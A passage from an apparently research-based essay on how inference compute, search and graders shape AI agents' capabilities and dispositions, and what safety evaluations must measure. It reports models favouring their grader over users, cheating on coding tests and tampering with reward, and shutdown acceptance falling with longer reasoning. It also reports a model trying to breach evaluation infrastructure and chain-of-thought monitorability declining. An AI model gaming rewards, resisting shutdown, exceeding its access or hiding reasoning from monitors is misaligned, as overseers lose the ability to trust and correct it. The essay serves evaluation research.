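Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, company leaders and EU law changed much less. This makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later checkpoints were better at absorbing documents.

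They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests when another group trained it. When they reversed the grader's supposed preference on one point of coding style, the cheating model's choices shifted by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is better evidence than written reasoning, but the trend comes from a single training run, before safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also requires further training on the documents, which may change the model in other ways.

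The results support Turner's account of how reward works. If a model already reasons about its grader, and that reasoning leads to higher scores, reinforcement will strengthen it. But the results count against the prediction that reward would remain a minor motive. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but hidden text showed that the grader would reward an even one. The model chose to satisfy the grader, which is the kind of choice Turner's essay used to define a reward optimiser.

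Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce an agent that reliably tampers with the reward signal itself, and cites an experiment in which a Claude model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. An agent can seek a grader's approval without trying to take control of the grader. We also don't know why the o3 checkpoints seek that approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that aim for reward from models that aim for influence after deployment, which might pursue reward only as long as it helped them to be selected. Both differ from a model that has memorised a trick for passing faulty tests.

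The experiments also bear on Millidge's contrast. The learned delivery policy had no input for its firm's new objective. In a model that has learned to do whatever its grader wants, the model's belief about the grader acts somewhat like such an input. When that belief changes, the model's behaviour can change a great deal without search or new examples of how to act.

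## What safety evaluations have to measure in a hybrid agent

A model's beliefs about its grader can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. So can the choices of whoever runs the hybrid agent, who decides how many tokens it can use, how many answers the program draws, which tools it can call and what scores the results. GPT-4, for example, solved far more of the number puzzles with a tree search than with a single chain of thought.

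An agent's result on a test depends on the network's weights, the token budget, the number of samples and the scorer. A typical evaluation reports the result for one combination of these. If a user later raises the token budget or replaces the scorer, they are running an agent that nobody has tested, even though the model has the same name and weights.

Safety evaluations measure an agent's capability, meaning what it can do, and its disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. Both can change with the agent's compute budget.

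### How capability grows with the budget

The most systematic evidence on capability comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The study tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Its main experiment used five of those benchmarks to test three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had five runs at every task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been received. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and when a run's text grew too long, a summary replaced the older parts.

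| Benchmark | Usual budget in published tests (tokens) | Largest budget in this study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
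| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench have different explanations. On SWE-Bench Pro, the largest budget was less than twice the usual one, which left little room for a large gain. On HealthBench, it was 625 times the usual one and still added almost nothing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but that gain starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, well below the upper end of the usual range. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The average gain was 1.4 problems, and gains varied widely between models.

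Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved more tasks, often harder ones, though not always with fewer tokens. On every benchmark except HealthBench, they also succeeded more consistently across repeated runs. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally continued to improve at larger budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate how much better a new model is than an old one. However, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

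AISI also estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The larger budget also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper. For example, if a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it would double every 2.9 months on a trend 60% steeper.

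The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts them off first. In AISI's data, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The relationship is noisy, and AISI has tested it only on cybersecurity and software tasks.

An earlier study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found the same pattern across a set of cybersecurity tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would pass a danger threshold of 20% at around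 14 million tokens, which a test that stopped at 2 million would not reveal.

The study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the program around it.

### Feedback and the way the budget is divided

A test has to specify what feedback the model gets as well as its token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and only 9.3 when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on success rates on the other three benchmarks. Telling a model whether each answer is right gives it a perfect scorer. Real users have one for some tasks, such as code with good tests, but not for most open-ended tasks.

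They also split the same total budget into ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. This raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Separate attempts help when a task needs a fresh idea, but each attempt must be long enough to make progress.

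The way the study counts successes matters too. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens that run $i$ has used when it first submits a correct answer. On a pass-or-fail task, the run's score with a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Evaluators can therefore draw the whole curve from one set of long runs. But the curve cannot fall, because a later wrong answer does not cancel an earlier right one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

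When testing for a dangerous capability, it makes sense to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, provided a malicious user could recognise the right answer. This measure is much less informative about the answer an ordinary user would receive, and it cannot detect harm from longer reasoning.

### When longer reasoning makes behaviour worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for such harm in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by scoring final answers at different reasoning lengths. One task mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study,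 the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples with correct grades largely fixed the problem.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by asking for a certain amount or by drawing five answers to each question and ranking them by length. With the second method, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit task with five distractions fell from 70% to 30%. Length may not have caused those errors, because models also tend to write more when they have trouble with a question. The results from requested lengths are better evidence of cause.

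Gema and colleagues also ran 15 multiple-choice tests of attitudes relevant to safety. In one, the model had to say how it felt about being turned off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and in 47% with the longest reasoning. OpenAI's o3 rose slightly from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71–72%. Most results on the other tests changed little with longer reasoning or were noisy.

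This is modest evidence that dispositions worsen with reasoning. The researchers singled out the shutdown test because its trends were clear, so it is not typical of the 15 tests. The models are from 2025, and choosing an answer about shutdown is very different from resisting shutdown. Still, a developer who had tested Sonnet 4 only without reasoning would have missed a 13-point drop.

Changes in capability and disposition can also multiply. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in 10% of opportunities when it reasons a little and in 20% when it reasons a lot, and its attempts succeed 5% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. Successful violations then rise from 0.5% of opportunities to 6%, a factor of 12. Testing only capability across reasoning budgets would show a factor of 6, and testing only disposition would show a factor of 2.

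### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act applies its rules on "systemic risk" to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that run-time compute weakens such rules. DeepSeek-R1 took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, below the EU's threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

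Using results on a set of difficult science questions, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times ($10^{1.4}$) as much at run time. To reach the same score, models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about $10^{24}$ needed 1.6 million. Those token counts differ by a factor of only 14 ($10^{1.16}$), which is close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex. Both 14 and 25 fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100. A smaller model also usually needs less computation per token, so the factor in computation may be even lower than 14.

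Even if a smaller model needs 25 times as much computation per answer, it can use less in total for someone with only a few questions. Suppose a developer trains with $10^{24}$ operations instead of $10^{25}$, and an answer from the larger model takes $2 \times 10^{16}$. The smaller model then needs an extra $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations per answer, but its training saved $9 \times 10^{24}$, so it uses less computation overall until it has given about 19 million answers. A popular chatbot would soon pass that number, while a small group working on a few hundred hard problems never would. A training threshold therefore limits mass use with little computation per answer more than it limits what a determined user can do occasionally.

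Inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point, because the best performance still needs both. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and adding tokens eventually stopped helping. The comparison is loose because the models came from different developers and times. A cleaner comparison is between two open models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher throughout. It also gained five times as much per additional token on a scientific coding benchmark, although the smaller model gained more per token on at least one other benchmark. On this evidence, a training compute threshold remains useful, but regulators should expect models somewhat below it to match the abilities of models above it.

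Training on the results of search is harder to regulate. Ruiloba Portilla cannot tell from public data how much developers train this way, but finds that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. Generating good training examples by search is also becoming much cheaper. A threshold that excludes the computation used to generate those examples would miss much of what went into the model.

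Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This could work for models that people use through a company's servers. But the developer of a model with public weights cannot control the budget, so evaluators have to estimate how large a budget users could afford.

### A test plan for one agent

Suppose a railway uses an agent to plan each week's track repairs. A program samples $n$ draft plans from a language model, a reward model gives higher scores to plans with less predicted delay, and the program submits the draft with the highest score. The agent must never postpone a safety inspection without an engineer's approval, but the language model breaks this rule in one draft out of 500. The reward model gives those drafts its highest scores because fewer inspections mean fewer delays.

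The evaluators first test the network alone, with one draft per plan. A test of 300 plans has only a 45% chance of including a violation, so the agent would probably pass. The evaluators then repeat the test with larger searches.

| Drafts per plan | Submitted plans that break the rule | Plans needed for a 95% chance of seeing a violation | Total drafts for those plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,497 |
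| 16 | 3.2% | 94 | 1,504 |
| 64 | 12% | 24 | 1,536 |
| 256 | 40% | 6 | 1,536 |

The computation needed to find the problem hardly changes, but the number of submitted plans that a person has to read falls from about 1,500 to six. This works only because the reward model favours the violation. If it penalised postponed inspections, a larger search would hide the network's tendency to postpone them, and the problem could return as soon as somebody changed the reward model. Evaluators therefore need results for the network alone as well as for the search.

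Next, they select again from the 256 stored drafts for each plan, using a scorer that heavily penalises missed inspections. The violations almost disappear, so most of the problem lies in the original reward model. They also try a scorer that rewards missed inspections, to see what the same network could produce for someone with bad intentions. With best-of-n, they can reuse the stored drafts, but with a tree search they would have to run the search again, because the scores determine which branches are expanded.

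The evaluators then try unfamiliar cases at both small and large budgets. They might simulate a flood that closes two lines, or a new type of train that needs twice as many inspections. The most useful cases separate goals that usually lead to the same plan, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The evaluators can also train an attacker to look for weaknesses.

At least one test case should be impossible to solve properly. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible because it was misconfigured. The model tried to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but evaluators looking only at the score would have seen just a failed task.

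Later, the developer trains the network on the winners from searches of 256 drafts. If the network learns their distribution exactly, it will break the rule in 40% of single drafts, so the original result of 0.2% will be out of date. If the program then draws 16 drafts from the new network, more than 99.9% of submitted plans will break the rule. An evaluator who looked only at the drop from 256 drafts to 16 would think the agent had become safer.

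Finally, the evaluators can train probes on activations from early in a draft to predict whether the plan will postpone an inspection. They can then edit those activations to check whether the plan depends on them.

| Test | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | rare habits, and behaviour that needs search or long reasoning | many short runs |
| Several search budgets | behaviour beyond the largest budget, and habits that the scorer hides | long runs |
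| Different scorer | goals held in the weights, and plans the model never drafts | little for stored drafts, a full rerun for a tree search |
| Unfamiliar cases | situations nobody imagined, and behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test | experts' time |
| Retest after training on search results | changes since the latest retest | repeating the other tests after each update |
| Probes for internal planning | plans in a form the probe cannot read | access to the weights, and researchers' time |

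The long runs may be affordable. In AISI's March tests, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, running 100 tasks five times each would cost $5,000. Repeating them with a second scorer, and doing both again after retraining, would bring the total to $20,000. Harder tasks could cost much more. Tests of disposition also need separate runs at each reasoning setting, because a model may change how it reasons in response to a tighter limit.

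To decide when a budget is large enough, evaluators can check whether the curve is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues use the slope over the last doubling,

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y(B)$ is the success rate at the largest budget $B$. They call growth weak if $g$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase. If the railway agent solved 30% of its hardest cases with 25 million tokens and 32% with 50 million, $g$ would be 6.6, and the result would be only a lower bound on its capability. Even a flat curve may start to rise again with better tools or a different search program.

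### What visible reasoning leaves out

Reading an agent's chain of thought probably does not remove the need for these tests. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers invest in such monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

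In the railway example, the text the model wrote while producing the submitted plan covers one of 256 drafts. It contains nothing about the other 255, or about the reward model giving higher scores to plans that postpone inspections. To reconstruct the choice, evaluators need the discarded drafts and their scores, which the program can store.

A model can also do much of its computation internally, between the tokens it writes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

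One of these properties is how much a model needs to write to solve a problem. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model did so well that the tasks could barely measure it. Progress has been faster than the trend in Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the time horizon doubled roughly every year.

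Calculation of this kind leaves no trace in the text, even if it includes a comparison of options.

The reasoning a model does write down may also become less informative. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control the contents of its chain of thought. An earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the leading models of its time. The two studies used different measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the GPT-6 Astra model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models.

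Developers can recover some visibility by using more run-time compute. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model with more reasoning could match a larger one with little reasoning and be easier to monitor. This moves part of the work out of the weights and into text that a monitor can read. The railway could easily do this for one plan a week, but a service that answers millions of questions a day would lose much of the compute that amortised optimisation saves.
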